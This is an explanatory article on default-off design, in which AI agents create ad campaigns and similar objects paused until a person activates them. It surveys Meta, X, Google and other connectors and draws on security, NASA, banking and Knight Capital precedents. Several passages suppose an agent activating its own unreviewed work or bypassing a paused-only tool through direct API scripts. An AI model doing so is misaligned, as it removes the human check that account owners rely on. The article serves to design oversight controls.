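# Default-off design for AI-initiated changes: creating objects in a paused state until a person enables them

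## What it means for an AI agent to create something switched off

In default-off design, anything an AI agent creates in a computer system starts switched off and needs a separate step to go live. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, that carries out a task by calling software tools, often many in a row. The agent might create an advertising campaign, a security rule, a database record or a scheduled job. While the new object is off, it should spend no money and affect nobody, which gives a person time to review it.

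Suppose that late on a Friday afternoon, the owner of a small shop asks an agent to build an advertising campaign with a budget of 50 dollars a day. The agent creates one campaign, four ad sets and twelve ads, 17 objects in all, but wrongly sets the budget to 5,000 dollars a day.

On Meta's advertising platform, a campaign is the top level and has a single objective, such as more visits to a website. It contains ad sets, each with its own audience and schedule, and each ad set contains ads, which hold the pictures and text that people see. The shop's budget belongs to the campaign, and the platform divides it among the four ad sets. Meta's *Advantage Campaign Budget* described this option in June 2026.

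An agent can easily set an advertising budget 100 times too high. Meta takes budgets in the smallest unit of a currency, so a program that wants 20 dollars a day sends the number 2000, according to Meta's *Budgets*, a documentation page dated November 2025. An agent that correctly converts 50 dollars to 5000, then mistakes 5000 for a dollar figure and converts again, sends 500000 and orders 5,000 dollars a day. That number is valid, and some businesses do spend that much.

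If the 17 objects start live at 5 p.m. on Friday and nobody checks them until 9 a.m. on Monday, the campaign runs for 64 hours. At an even pace, it spends about $13,300, when the owner expected about $133. A single day could cost as much as $6,250, because Meta treats a daily budget as an average and may exceed it by up to 25 percent when opportunities are good. A real campaign might spend less, for instance if few people fit the audience. Pausing the campaign on Monday stops further spending but doesn't recover the money already spent.

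Now suppose all 17 objects start paused. The same wrong figure sits in the account all weekend and costs nothing. On Monday the owner opens the campaign, sees 5,000 where 50 should be, corrects it and switches everything on. The owner has lost a weekend of advertising and a few minutes. But the owner might also glance at the pictures, miss the budget and switch everything on anyway, in which case the loss begins on Monday. Default-off design leaves the error in place but gives someone a chance to find it before it costs money.

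Whether that chance is worth the wait depends on the probability *p* that the agent's work contains a costly error, the probability *d* that a person who checks the work catches it, the loss *L* if nobody does, and the cost *c* of checking and waiting. Starting objects switched off is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*. If *L* is the weekend's overspend of roughly 13,200 dollars, the owner catches half of such errors, and checking and waiting cost 200 dollars per campaign, the pause is worthwhile when more than about 3 percent of campaigns contain an error of this size. If the worst possible loss were 300 dollars, the same check would not be worthwhile even if every campaign contained an error.

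### How an agent reaches an account

There is no agreed definition of an agent, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges. For that study, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counted any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* puts more weight on self-direction, meaning that the model decides how to reach the user's goal instead of following a fixed script. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering, an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs a person's input.

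The model acts on the advertising account only through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and the values to use. Other software runs the operation and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this loop. If one call creates one object, the shop's campaign takes at least 17 calls. The call with the wrong budget would return a success message, so the agent would have little reason to stop there.

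To carry out a tool call, the software uses the platform's application programming interface (API), the set of requests that the platform accepts from programs. Meta's *Basic Ad Creation*, dated June 2026, gives sample requests. The one for a campaign has a few fields, including a name, an objective and a status of PAUSED, while the one for an ad has the status ACTIVE. One word in a request can therefore account for the difference between the shop's two weekends. The samples also show that an agent has to build from the top down, because a new ad set needs the identifying number of its campaign, and a new ad needs that of its ad set. With default-off design, the upper objects can exist without running while the agent adds the lower ones.

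A connector is software that lets an agent read and change an outside account. According to Anthropic, a Claude user picks a connector from a directory, signs in to the outside service and approves access, and can then make requests in ordinary language. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to many outside systems in the same way. An MCP connector gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. Meta's *Ads MCP Server* is an MCP connector for advertising accounts.

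The connector is a natural place for default-off design because whoever builds it decides what each tool does. A tool for creating campaigns could omit the status field from the agent's inputs and always send PAUSED. The platform's API would still accept ACTIVE from other programs.

### The states an object passes through

Default-off design creates a small state machine, a scheme in which an object is always in one of a few states and only certain steps lead from one state to another. An inactive object exists in the system but cannot have its main effect because it is paused, disabled or still in draft. A live object is switched on and can spend money or affect people or systems. Activation turns an inactive object into a live one, and the reviewer is the person who inspects an inactive object and decides whether to activate it.

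| Step | State before | State after | In the shop's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | None | Inactive | The agent builds 17 paused objects |
| Review | Inactive | Inactive | The owner reads the settings and corrects the budget |
| Activate | Inactive | Live | The owner switches on the campaign, ad sets and ads |
| Pause | Live | Inactive | The owner stops the campaign; money already spent stays spent |
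| Delete | Inactive or live | Deleted | The owner discards the campaign |

No row leads from nothing straight to live, and that missing row is what makes the design default-off.

Unlike the other steps, review need not change an object's state, so an account may show that somebody activated a campaign without showing that anybody read it first. Pausing an object makes it inactive again but doesn't undo what it did while active, so a campaign that has never run and one that ran all weekend can have the same label.

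Real platforms have more states than this. Meta's *Manage Your Ad Object's Status*, dated November 2025, also describes an archived state, from which an object can move only to deleted. Nothing can leave the deleted state. Meta calls every object that is neither archived nor deleted "live", so a paused campaign counts as live. This is nearly the opposite of the word's ordinary meaning and can mislead someone reading an account's settings.

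On Meta's platform, pausing a campaign pauses everything beneath it, while pausing an ad does not affect its ad set or campaign. An ad can therefore run only if the ad, its ad set and its campaign are all on. If the agent had paused only the campaign, switching it on would start all twelve ads. Because all 17 objects are paused, the owner also has to switch on at least one ad set and one of its ads before anything runs. The owner can start a single ad and watch it for a day, though that ad could draw on the whole campaign budget.

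### Three conditions for protection

Creating an object in a paused state protects people only if the object has no effect while paused, activating it is a separate step, and a person controls that step. If any of these conditions fails, an error can cause damage before anyone has had a chance to check the object.

The shop's paused campaign is harmless because the harm would come from showing ads, and a paused campaign shows none. But if creating a record sent an email to a customer, the email would go out before anyone opened the record, even if the record were marked "draft" or "paused". Such a status holds back only the effects that the system ties to activation rather than creation.

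Creation and activation are not separate if a single request can do both. The owner could instruct the agent to always create objects paused, which might usually work, but this safeguard depends on the same agent that got the budget wrong by a factor of 100 and could also get the status wrong. A creation tool that can only produce inactive objects prevents that error for every call made through it, but not for changes made by another route, such as a second connector or a script the agent writes to call the API directly.

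A person's control depends on who or what holds activation authority, the technical permission to activate an object. An agent with this permission could build a paused campaign and activate it a minute later. Creation and activation would be separate steps, and the campaign would be harmless between them, but nobody would have checked it. This is a practical concern because X and Meta's *Ad creation and management* both list activation among the tools their connectors give to agents. Account owners on Meta can, however, set rules on what an agent may do, according to *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026).

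### Dry runs, prompts, caps and undo

Default-off design is easy to confuse with several other safeguards that also stand between an agent's mistake and its consequences.

A dry run tests a request without creating anything. In Google's advertising API, as of July 2026, a program can ask the platform to validate a request without executing it. Kubernetes (2019), a system for running software across many machines, has a similar mode. The server fills in default values, checks the object and returns the finished version without storing it. A dry run of the shop's campaign would probably have passed, because 5,000 dollars is a valid budget, and it would have left nothing in the account for the owner to open on Monday.

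An approval prompt appears before an agent's action runs, and nothing happens until a person accepts or refuses it. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but it does not prescribe how an application should ask. In Claude, the choices include "Allow once" and "Always allow", and the second ends the prompts for that tool. If every creation needed approval, the owner would face 17 prompts on Friday afternoon, one of them with the wrong budget, and the agent would have to wait for each answer. With default-off design, the agent finishes its work and the owner sees the assembled campaign when they choose. An application can also combine the two safeguards by asking for approval at the moment of activation.

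A spending cap is a limit enforced by the system that executes the spending, and it acts on objects that are already live. Google's *Account budgets* describes one that applies on top of the daily budgets of individual campaigns. On Meta, according to Jon Loomer's *How to Set an Account Spending Limit*, all ads in the account pause once spending reaches the limit. With 500 dollars left under such a limit, the shop's faulty campaign would stop after about two and a half hours, even if nobody noticed the fault. The owner would lose nearly all of the 500 dollars, and any other ads in the account would stop too. Creating the campaign in a paused state would prevent the whole loss, but only if somebody noticed the fault before enabling it.

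An undo function works after the event, and only on what the system can restore. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) points out that permission to call a tool does not establish that a mistake made with it can be undone. Its experiments with files, databases and browsers showed that recovery depends on whether the earlier state was saved and on what has changed since. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that undo should be judged by its consequences and not by the command alone, because cancelling a tool call does not remove data already copied. If the owner deletes the live campaign on Monday, the ads stop but the 13,300-dollar bill remains. Deleting the paused campaign comes much closer to a true undo, because it had shown no ads and spent no money.

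## Where the practice came from

Default-off design combines habits from computer security, spaceflight, banking, databases and software releases. People in each field were solving their own problem, in most cases decades before AI agents existed. Their solutions are similar, but they didn't necessarily copy one another.

### A safe starting state

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Saltzer and Schroeder, listed eight principles for designing secure computers. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is to base access on permission rather than exclusion. A file, for example, starts closed to everyone and opens only to people a rule allows in, instead of starting open with a list of people to keep out. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

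They reasoned partly that the designers of a large system will think too little about some of its many objects, and a default of no access keeps those objects closed. They also considered how each kind of mechanism goes wrong. If a mechanism that grants permission contains a mistake, it tends to shut out somebody who should have access, and people notice quickly. A mistake in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let in somebody who should be kept out, which can go unnoticed for a long time because everything seems to work.

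Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about access to information, but the same asymmetry applies to the shop's advertising. If an ad stays off by mistake, the owner sees no new visitors and looks for the reason, whereas an ad that starts by mistake may run until the bill arrives. The point about neglect also applies. If a connector pauses only the kinds of object on a list, any kind its builder forgot will start live. Pausing everything except the kinds on a list prevents this.

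The paper's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that somebody must follow before getting access, which gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is needed. This is close to the review step in default-off design. But Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that safeguards a user can deliberately bypass, though often essential for preventing accidents, are of little value against a deliberate attack. An instruction to create everything paused is a safeguard of this kind, and so is a paused-only tool that the agent can bypass.

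Spacecraft engineers apply a similar default to machines whose failure can kill people or end a mission. *SWE-134*, a page in NASA's software engineering handbook, lists twelve requirements for safety-critical and mission-critical software, including that it start in a known safe state, both the first time and after every restart. For a small project, that could mean starting with the motors powered off and communications disabled. Restarts matter because a machine that returned to its previous state after a crash might resume a dangerous action with nobody watching. The requirement is part of a directive (NASA, 2022) that expires in March 2027.

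Starting in a safe state does not correct a wrong number. The same handbook page describes the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, for which one program produced figures in pound-force seconds instead of the newton-seconds the mission needed. The shop's budget error was also a unit error. NASA separately requires software to check its inputs and outputs, and the page recommends testing explicitly that units agree. A range check would not have caught the shop's error, because the wrong budget was still a valid value.

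"Off" is not always the safe state. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a store's emergency exit, which lets people out in an emergency but doesn't let outsiders in. A door locked in both directions would keep thieves out but trap everyone inside during a fire. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, argues that denying access may no longer be a sufficient default now that cars, planes and household devices depend on connected computers. The case for starting a new security rule switched off is weaker than for a new advertising campaign, because the system stays exposed during the review, while a shop whose campaign is delayed loses a few days of sales.

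### Two actions or two people

A safe starting state offers little protection if a single slip can end it, so NASA requires that no single software event or action be able to initiate an identified hazard. It also requires an operator who overrides a software function to take at least two independent actions. One person can perform both. In NASA's examples, the operator presses two separate buttons, or enters a confirmation and then a verification code. The actions should use different controls or different parts of the software, so that one careless movement can't produce both. This works well against accidents, but it doesn't stop an operator who has misunderstood the situation and performs both actions deliberately.

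Engineers can also weaken a barrier without removing it, as NASA (2023) describes in a bulletin on circuits that fire explosive devices. NASA advises arming a circuit only when firing is imminent, so that it has no power until somebody intends to use it. In some recent programs, engineers had instead moved the arming step into ground equipment or software, which left the circuit powered up to the last few switches and ready to fire whether or not anybody intended to fire it. A paused campaign is in a similar condition if everything beneath it is on.

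NASA's definition of a hazardous command includes commands that cause harm directly and those that can reduce control over a hazard, for example by removing one of the barriers that contain it. By that standard, giving an agent permission to activate campaigns would count as hazardous even if the agent never used it, because the permission removes the barrier between creating a campaign and spending money on it.

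Two actions by the same person offer no protection if that person is dishonest. Saltzer and Schroeder addressed this with another of their principles, separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys, so one person's error or betrayal is not enough to cause harm. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command.

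Banks use maker-checker control, in which one employee, the maker, enters a transaction and another, the checker, authorises it. Until the checker does so, the payment exists in full and the checker can read every detail, but no money moves. This is probably the older practice closest to an agent's paused campaign. Oracle's *Maker – Checker*, part of its documentation for a bank payments system, describes a strict version in which another user with the necessary rights must authorise every operation.

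Regulators have made such controls compulsory, partly because of fraud by banks' own staff. RegAlert's *Circular on Implementation of two Factor Authentication for Internal Banking Processes* (2015) summarises an order in which a central bank, citing insider abuse, gave banks until the end of 2015 to introduce maker-checker control. SAMA's *Segregation of Functions* (2019), a Saudi central bank rule for branches of foreign banks, is less strict. It forbids giving one person unrestricted authority to initiate a transaction, commit the branch to it, make the payment and also account for it. Read literally, the rule would let one person do three of the four.

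Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody controls all of it. The practice is much older than computers, but in 1987 it became part of an influential model in computer security. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper that April. They argued that security research had concentrated on secrecy, which the military needed, and neglected integrity, which businesses needed. Integrity means that records are correct and change only in legitimate ways. They proposed to protect it with separation of duties, an audit trail and what they called well-formed transactions.

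A well-formed transaction lets users change data only through approved programs that keep it consistent. A clerk, for example, cannot edit an account balance directly, but can run a program that adds to one account whatever it takes from another. Someone must certify that each program keeps the data consistent, and the system then lists which users may run which programs on which data. Separation of duties also applies here, so a person who certifies a program may not run it.

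A connector tool that can create only paused campaigns is similar in some ways. But certifying a program once is different from checking each use of it. The tool could work as designed and still create a campaign with the wrong budget, and a checker would have to look at that campaign to catch the error.

The simplest way to separate duties is to make some employees permanent makers and others permanent checkers, but a small office may not have enough staff. Dynamic separation of duties is more flexible. It lets a clerk prepare some payment vouchers and issue cheques for others, but never issue a cheque for a voucher they prepared. The system has to record who prepared each voucher, just as a rule against agents activating their own work requires a record of what each agent created.

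Nash and Poland examined a product that businesses widely used to protect financial transactions. They found that it enforced a sensible policy, including separation of duties, even though it did not satisfy Clark and Wilson's rules.

### Holding finished work back

Maker-checker control delays a payment so that a person can judge it. Databases delay changes because some must happen in several places or not at all. When the shop sells a coat online, it has to reduce the stock count in one database and record the payment in another. If a machine crashes between the two steps, the shop might take the money without reserving a coat, or reserve a coat nobody has paid for.

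Database engineers developed two-phase commit in the 1970s to prevent this. A program called the coordinator directs the databases through four steps:

1. Each database makes its change provisionally and locks the records involved, so that no other work can alter them.
2. The coordinator asks every database to prepare. A database that can go ahead saves enough information to finish or reverse the change even after a crash, then answers yes. A database that can't go ahead answers no and cancels its change.
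3. The coordinator decides. If every answer is yes, it writes the decision to commit in its own permanent log, and from that moment the sale counts as made. If any answer is no or fails to arrive in time, it decides to cancel.
4. The coordinator sends its decision to the databases, which make their changes permanent or reverse them, release the locks and confirm that they have finished.

The first phase ends when the databases have responded, and the second consists of making the decision and carrying it out. Between the phases, the stock change and the payment record are ready, but neither has taken effect.

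During this waiting period, a database that has replied yes can no longer back out. If the coordinator crashes at that point, the database has no record of what the coordinator sent the others, so it can neither commit nor cancel safely. It has to keep its records locked while it waits, so a change that has not taken effect can still prevent other customers from buying the same coat.

Two-phase commit lets a system prepare several related changes and then make them take effect together, which is what the shop's owner wants from 17 paused advertising objects. But no one judges the changes during the process. A database's yes vote confirms only that it can make the change, not that the coat's price is right. The wait normally lasts a fraction of a second, whereas a paused campaign might wait all weekend. Write staging, which places a draft layer between an agent's action and the authoritative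 record, leaves time for a person to review the changes.

Software developers hold back finished code with feature flags, which are settings that a program checks as it runs to select one of two routes. For example, an online shop's developers can install a new checkout page on the web servers beside the old one and leave its flag off, so customers continue to see the old page. Later the developers can switch the flag on for staff, then for one customer in a hundred, then for everybody. If orders start to fail, switching the flag off brings back the old page without reinstalling anything. The flag separates deployment, which puts code on the servers, from release, which lets the code affect customers.

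In a dark launch, the new code processes real activity, but customers do not see the results. An online shop could send a copy of every order to its new checkout code, compare the totals with those from the old code, and then discard the new totals. The developers would learn whether the new code calculates prices correctly and whether the servers can handle the load. The new code can still cause harm, though. If it also charged the customer's card, every customer would pay twice. The developers have to find and block each such effect before they start.

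Flags also make software harder to test. Each one creates two versions of part of the program, so ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations, most of which nobody will ever try. Code behind a flag that stays off goes unused while developers keep changing the program around it, and after a few years nobody may know what would happen if the flag were turned on.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than 460 million dollars in 2012 after accidentally reactivating code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the country's stock markets, investigated and published a detailed account in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

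The code belonged to a program that split customers' orders into smaller orders and sent them to the market. One of its functions, Power Peg, used a counter to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares to fill the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight's developers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which from then on would not stop when an order was filled. Nothing started Power Peg for the next seven years, so nobody found the fault.

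In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's developers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. An order carrying the flag would run the new code only on servers where it had replaced the old code. Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

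On the morning of August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth server the same flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and in other stocks it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of trading.

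Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. The emails described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

While the orders were still going out, Knight's staff made the problem worse by undoing the most recent change, a natural response when something breaks. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This restored the flag's old meaning on those servers, so flagged orders started Power Peg there as well.

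Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating. This might have reduced the loss, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Its main risk-monitoring tool relied on people watching a screen, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

The SEC concluded that a simple written double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the event. Testing Power Peg again in 2005 could have exposed the missing counter. Knight agreed to pay 12 million dollars in the SEC's first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013).

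Knight started Power Peg by accident when it reused Power Peg's flag to launch something else. Reviewers of paused objects usually guard against a different failure, in which someone examines an object and wrongly approves it. A new flag would probably have prevented the accident, since the eighth server would have had no code that responded to it. Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have removed the danger.

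The same reasoning applies to a campaign that an agent built last year and the shop never ran. Its prices may be out of date and the person who knew about its faulty budget may have left, yet a mistaken click or a script that switches on every paused campaign could still start it. Keeping an object paused makes sense while somebody is deciding whether to use it, but if they decide against it, the owner should delete it.

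## Paused campaigns in advertising accounts

By December 2026, Meta and X both offered connectors that let an agent build a whole advertising campaign, and both connectors create the campaign paused. Some other advertising interfaces give a new campaign whatever status the request specifies, at least one starts showing ads immediately, and Google's official connector cannot create campaigns.

### Building a campaign on Meta and X

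In April 2026 Meta released a command-line tool, which lets a developer or an agent manage ads with typed commands. Holstein, Mayberry and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Ads CLI*, give a sequence that builds and launches a single ad:

1. Create a campaign with a name, an objective and a daily budget. The sample budget, 5000, happens to be the correct figure for the shop's 50 dollars a day.
2. Create an ad set inside the campaign, with a target country, a bid and a goal such as clicks on a link. It needs no budget of its own if the campaign has one, according to Meta's tutorial.
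3. Create a creative, which stores the picture, text, headline and link that people will see.
4. Create an ad that places the creative in the ad set.
5. Set the campaign, the ad set and the ad to active, with a separate command for each.

The tool creates objects paused by default, so nothing runs before step 5. The creative is only stored content, and the sequence includes no command to activate it. If each of the shop's twelve ads had its own creative, the agent would need 29 commands to build the campaign and 17 more to launch it.

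Holstein and colleagues also describe options that suppress every prompt, so a script could go through all five steps unattended.

Meta's connector gives agents tools for similar steps. In Meta's tool list, dated July 14, 2026, the tools for creating campaigns, ad sets and ads each produce a paused object, and a separate tool activates an object at any of these levels. Pausing ad sets and ads matters most when an agent adds to a campaign that is already running. If the agent adds an ad to an active ad set in that campaign, only the ad's own paused status keeps it from starting.

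X launched its connector on August 24, 2026, with 23 tools, ten of which could change an account (Rijo, 2026, *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools*). By December, X's documentation listed 74 tools. An X campaign contains line items, X's equivalent of ad sets, and each promotes one or more posts.

The connector always creates campaigns and line items paused. X suggests testing it by asking for a paused campaign with a daily budget of $10 and a line item that bids $1 for clicks from users in the United States. The agent handles that one request by looking up how the account pays, creating the campaign and line item, and adding the targeting.

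X's promise covers campaigns and line items but does not mention promoted posts, and its instructions for going live list activation tools only for those two levels. If promoted posts need no activation, launching the shop's campaign on X would take five changes instead of 17, and a post added to a running line item could start at once.

X's documentation is inconsistent about where the budget belongs. The connector's instructions put it on the line item, but the suggested test sets a daily budget on the campaign, and X's general guide also describes the budget as part of the campaign. A reviewer should check both levels, because each line item's budget could look right by itself while the total is too high. If each line item has its own budget, an agent could give all four of the shop's line items the full 50 dollars, for a total of 200 dollars a day.

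### One switch or seventeen

An ad on Meta can run only when the ad, its ad set and its campaign are all on, and even then it may have to wait for Meta's review or for billing details.

Meta distinguishes the status someone chose for an object from its effective status, which also depends on the levels above it. According to Meta's *Ad Account, Ad Campaigns*, pausing a campaign gives the active objects beneath it the effective status CAMPAIGN_PAUSED. An ad with that status may start as soon as the campaign does, but an ad someone paused individually will stay off.

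How much work a launch takes, and how easily one can happen by accident, depends on which levels start paused. Suppose each of the shop's four ad sets contains three ads:

| What starts paused | Changes needed to launch all 12 ads | Ads that start if someone activates only the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign, ad sets and ads | 17 | 0 |
| Campaign and ad sets | 5 | 0 |
| Campaign only | 1 | 12 |

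Pausing only the campaign makes launch simple, but one mistaken click can start everything in it. Meta's basic sample requests create a paused campaign and an active ad, so copying them tends to produce this arrangement.

Pausing all 17 objects protects better against a slip, but it requires 16 extra changes and creates more ways to get the launch wrong. If the owner had a 1 percent chance of missing each switch, the chance of missing at least one would be about 16 percent.

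Some of these omissions would be hard to notice. If the owner forgot to enable one ad set, its three ads would stay off, but Meta would divide the campaign's budget among the other three ad sets, so total spending could look normal. The owner might not notice the mistake quickly, although Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to do so when a safeguard wrongly blocks something.

An agent could make the 17 changes faster than a person, but it might not finish them. Birch's *Meta MCP Tools*, a guide to an advertising assistant that uses Meta's connector, warns that the connector can limit how many items it updates in one run. For bulk changes, the guide recommends naming the exact campaigns, ad sets or ads. If the agent stopped partway, the result would depend on the order of its changes. Meta's April sequence activates the campaign, then the ad set, then the ad. With twelve ads, that order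 would start them one at a time, and the first could draw on the whole campaign budget while the rest were still off.

Activating the ads first, then the ad sets and finally the campaign avoids this. Nothing runs until the last change, so an interruption leaves all the ads off. Before switching on the campaign, the owner can check that the 16 objects beneath it are on. The drawback is that, for a short time, only the campaign's paused status keeps the ads from running.

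Spotify's *Publish or validate a draft campaign* describes a single request that can publish a draft campaign with its ad sets and ads. By default, the request only validates the draft, so a program has to ask for publication explicitly. The request can also include a version number for the draft and everything in it, which could help a program publish the same version that somebody reviewed.

Preparing ads early and keeping them paused can save time later, because Google reviews paused ads too, according to Optmyzr, whose software creates ads from templates. The ads can then be ready before a promotion begins. On Meta, correcting a budget before launch is also better because of the learning phase, when Meta works out how best to deliver the ads. PPC Land (2026) reported that this phase typically lasts until the ads have produced 50 of the results the advertiser wants, and that substantial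 changes to the budget, bidding, audience or creative can restart it.

### Defaults and fixed rules

If a paused default applies only when a request gives no status, an agent can override it by asking for a live campaign. X's documentation describes a stricter rule for its connector, under which the server creates every campaign paused regardless of the status requested. Meta says its command-line tool creates campaigns paused "by default", which could mean that callers can override the setting.

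In the Google Ads API, a new campaign's status defaults to ENABLED if the request does not specify one, according to *Campaign*, Google's reference page for version 22 of the API. If the request also leaves out an end date, the campaign is set to run indefinitely.

An enabled campaign shows nothing until it contains an ad. Because an agent creates the campaign before its ads, the first ad could start running while the agent is still working on the others, or before it has restricted the campaign to the right places or audience. Creating the campaign paused prevents this, even if nobody plans to review the finished campaign.

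The code samples in Google's *Add campaigns*, written for version 26, set each campaign to PAUSED rather than relying on the default, and advise developers to enable it only when the targeting and ads are ready. The budget is 500,000 millionths of a currency unit, or 0.50, so a developer who enabled a sample campaign by mistake would probably lose little. Several samples also set the start date to the following day, which would be a weak safeguard alone because an enabled campaign can begin on its start date without further action.

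Other platforms have different defaults. In Taboola's API, a new campaign is active unless the caller changes the setting, according to Taboola's *is_active*. In a sample from X's underlying API, a request that omits the status returns a paused campaign. An agent that assumed other platforms worked like X could therefore omit the status on Google or Taboola and accidentally create a live campaign.

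Having no default status prevents a campaign from being created as active just because a request left the status out. OpenAI's *Campaigns*, which documents an interface for placing ads in ChatGPT, requires every request that creates a campaign to specify active or paused. However, the page's main sample sets the status to "active", so an agent that copied it would create an active campaign. If the agent also left out the locations, most kinds of campaign could target every available place.

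Meta's API also lets the caller choose whether a new campaign starts paused, but a connector can make that choice for the agent. The *meta_create_campaign* tool in AdCrunch's third-party connector always creates Meta campaigns paused.

A platform can enforce a stricter rule on its own servers. On the advertising platform Thrad, every new campaign starts paused and under review, and requests to activate it fail until Thrad approves the campaign. The caller cannot grant that approval through the API. The owner still needs to review the campaign, because Thrad has no obvious way to know that a valid budget of $5,000 should have been $50.

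According to *About the Campaign API*, updated on November 11, 2026, the website builder Wix lets a program create a Google Ads campaign as DRAFT, to launch later, or as LIVE, to start right away. An agent could follow default-off design by always choosing DRAFT, but the interface doesn't require it to.

Wix usefully distinguishes drafts that have never run, which a program launches, from campaigns that somebody paused after they went live, which a program resumes. Meta's labels don't make this distinction.

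*Create Google Ads campaign*, from the app-building service Base44, documents a default-on interface that creates a campaign and starts serving it. The interface was still in beta in late 2026. Its requests have no status field, so a program cannot ask for a paused campaign. Base44 creates the campaign paused only if it has not yet verified the app's conversion tracking, which records what people do after they click an ad. Callers need to check the status in the response to see whether the campaign is running.

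That exception would not protect the shop from its budget error, because conversion tracking can work while the budget is wrong. Base44 accepts daily budgets of up to 162,750 in the account's currency, far above the mistaken 5,000. If the account had a valid payment method and working tracking, the campaign could start spending as soon as Google was ready to show the ads.

Starting campaigns live also makes a timeout more expensive. If Google takes too long to respond, Base44 may return an error even though the campaign is already live. An agent that retries after the error could create a second live campaign, so Base44 tells callers to check which campaigns exist before retrying. If both campaigns started paused, the duplicate would cost nothing while the owner found and deleted it.

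A person who wants to look over a campaign first can save it in Base44 as a brief, a plan that never reaches Google Ads. The brief spends no money, but Google also can't review it before launch. The owner has to choose to write a brief, because the request that creates a campaign doesn't require one.

### Connectors that cannot create campaigns

Some companies have limited their connectors to reading data. Google and Amazon began this way, and Adform, an advertising technology company, released 29 read-only functions for agents in July 2026, according to Rijo's report on X. With a read-only connector, an agent can find the shop's wrong budget but can't create or correct the campaign.

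These limits can change quickly. By the time its open beta began in February 2026, Amazon's connector could create, update and delete campaigns. *Introducing the Amazon Ads MCP Server* (Despins, 2026) described a tool that turns one prompt into a complete campaign needing only "review and approval". That suggests a check before launch, but the announcement does not specify whether the campaign starts paused or what would stop it from running without approval. An advertiser should find out both before giving the tool a real budget.

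Google's guide describes its connector as read-only and lists three tools, which find accounts, retrieve data and look up the available fields. But *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a version Google released on November 2, 2026 added four tools that can change an account. The new tools create assets such as images and links, upload videos to YouTube, manage labels, and attach labels to campaigns and other objects. They cannot create campaigns or change budgets, bids or keywords.

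Each change made through the new tools goes through a dry run before it takes effect, but Google left the tools on by default. A new installation that follows the guide includes them unless somebody turns them off in a configuration file. For this platform, the released software is better evidence than the guide, which described the connector as read-only. An advertising agency that approved the connector because of that description could give its agents write access without realising it.

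An account owner can also make a connector read-only even if it supports creating and editing campaigns. On X, the owner can leave out write permission when signing in, which makes the creation and editing tools fail. On Meta, the account rules that Levitan and Patel describe can let an agent read performance data but not change campaigns or budgets. Either restriction avoids the risk of letting the agent make changes, but the owner also loses the time it could save by building paused campaigns through the connector.

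A read-only connector restricts only what an agent does through that connector. Google recommends pairing its read-only connector with a coding assistant that can generate scripts to change an account through the Google Ads API. A script that creates a campaign should explicitly set the campaign's status to PAUSED, because the default documented for version 22 of the API is enabled.

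## Drafts, pending records and report-only rules

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, propose write staging for public bodies and other regulated organisations, to keep an agent's drafts apart from the authoritative record, the version an organisation relies on. They distinguish an agent's autonomy, meaning how much it does without a person's involvement, from its agency, meaning what it can see and change. Each has five levels. An agent at agency level 3 can read outside systems but not change them, and the two levels above that cover changes:

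- **Level 4** covers changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts, pending records and editable fields. For example, an agent writes a pending case note, which a caseworker can correct before submitting it.
- **Level 5** covers changes that are costly to undo, such as payments, final submissions and updates to authoritative records. For example, an agent submits a filing, and withdrawing it takes a formal cancellation or an appeal.

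Write staging turns a level 5 change into a level 4 change until somebody promotes the draft. This requires the system of record to support a two-phase write, in which a propose step creates a provisional record and a commit step makes it authoritative. If the draft is wrong, somebody can discard it without changing the authoritative record. A two-phase write is different from two-phase commit between databases.

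If a system can't hold drafts, Safin and Balta suggest adding a staging layer outside it and having a person start the commit, though this adds delay. A simple version would be a spreadsheet of proposed changes that a clerk checks before a program copies them into the real database. The staging layer protects the database only if the agent can't also write to the database directly.

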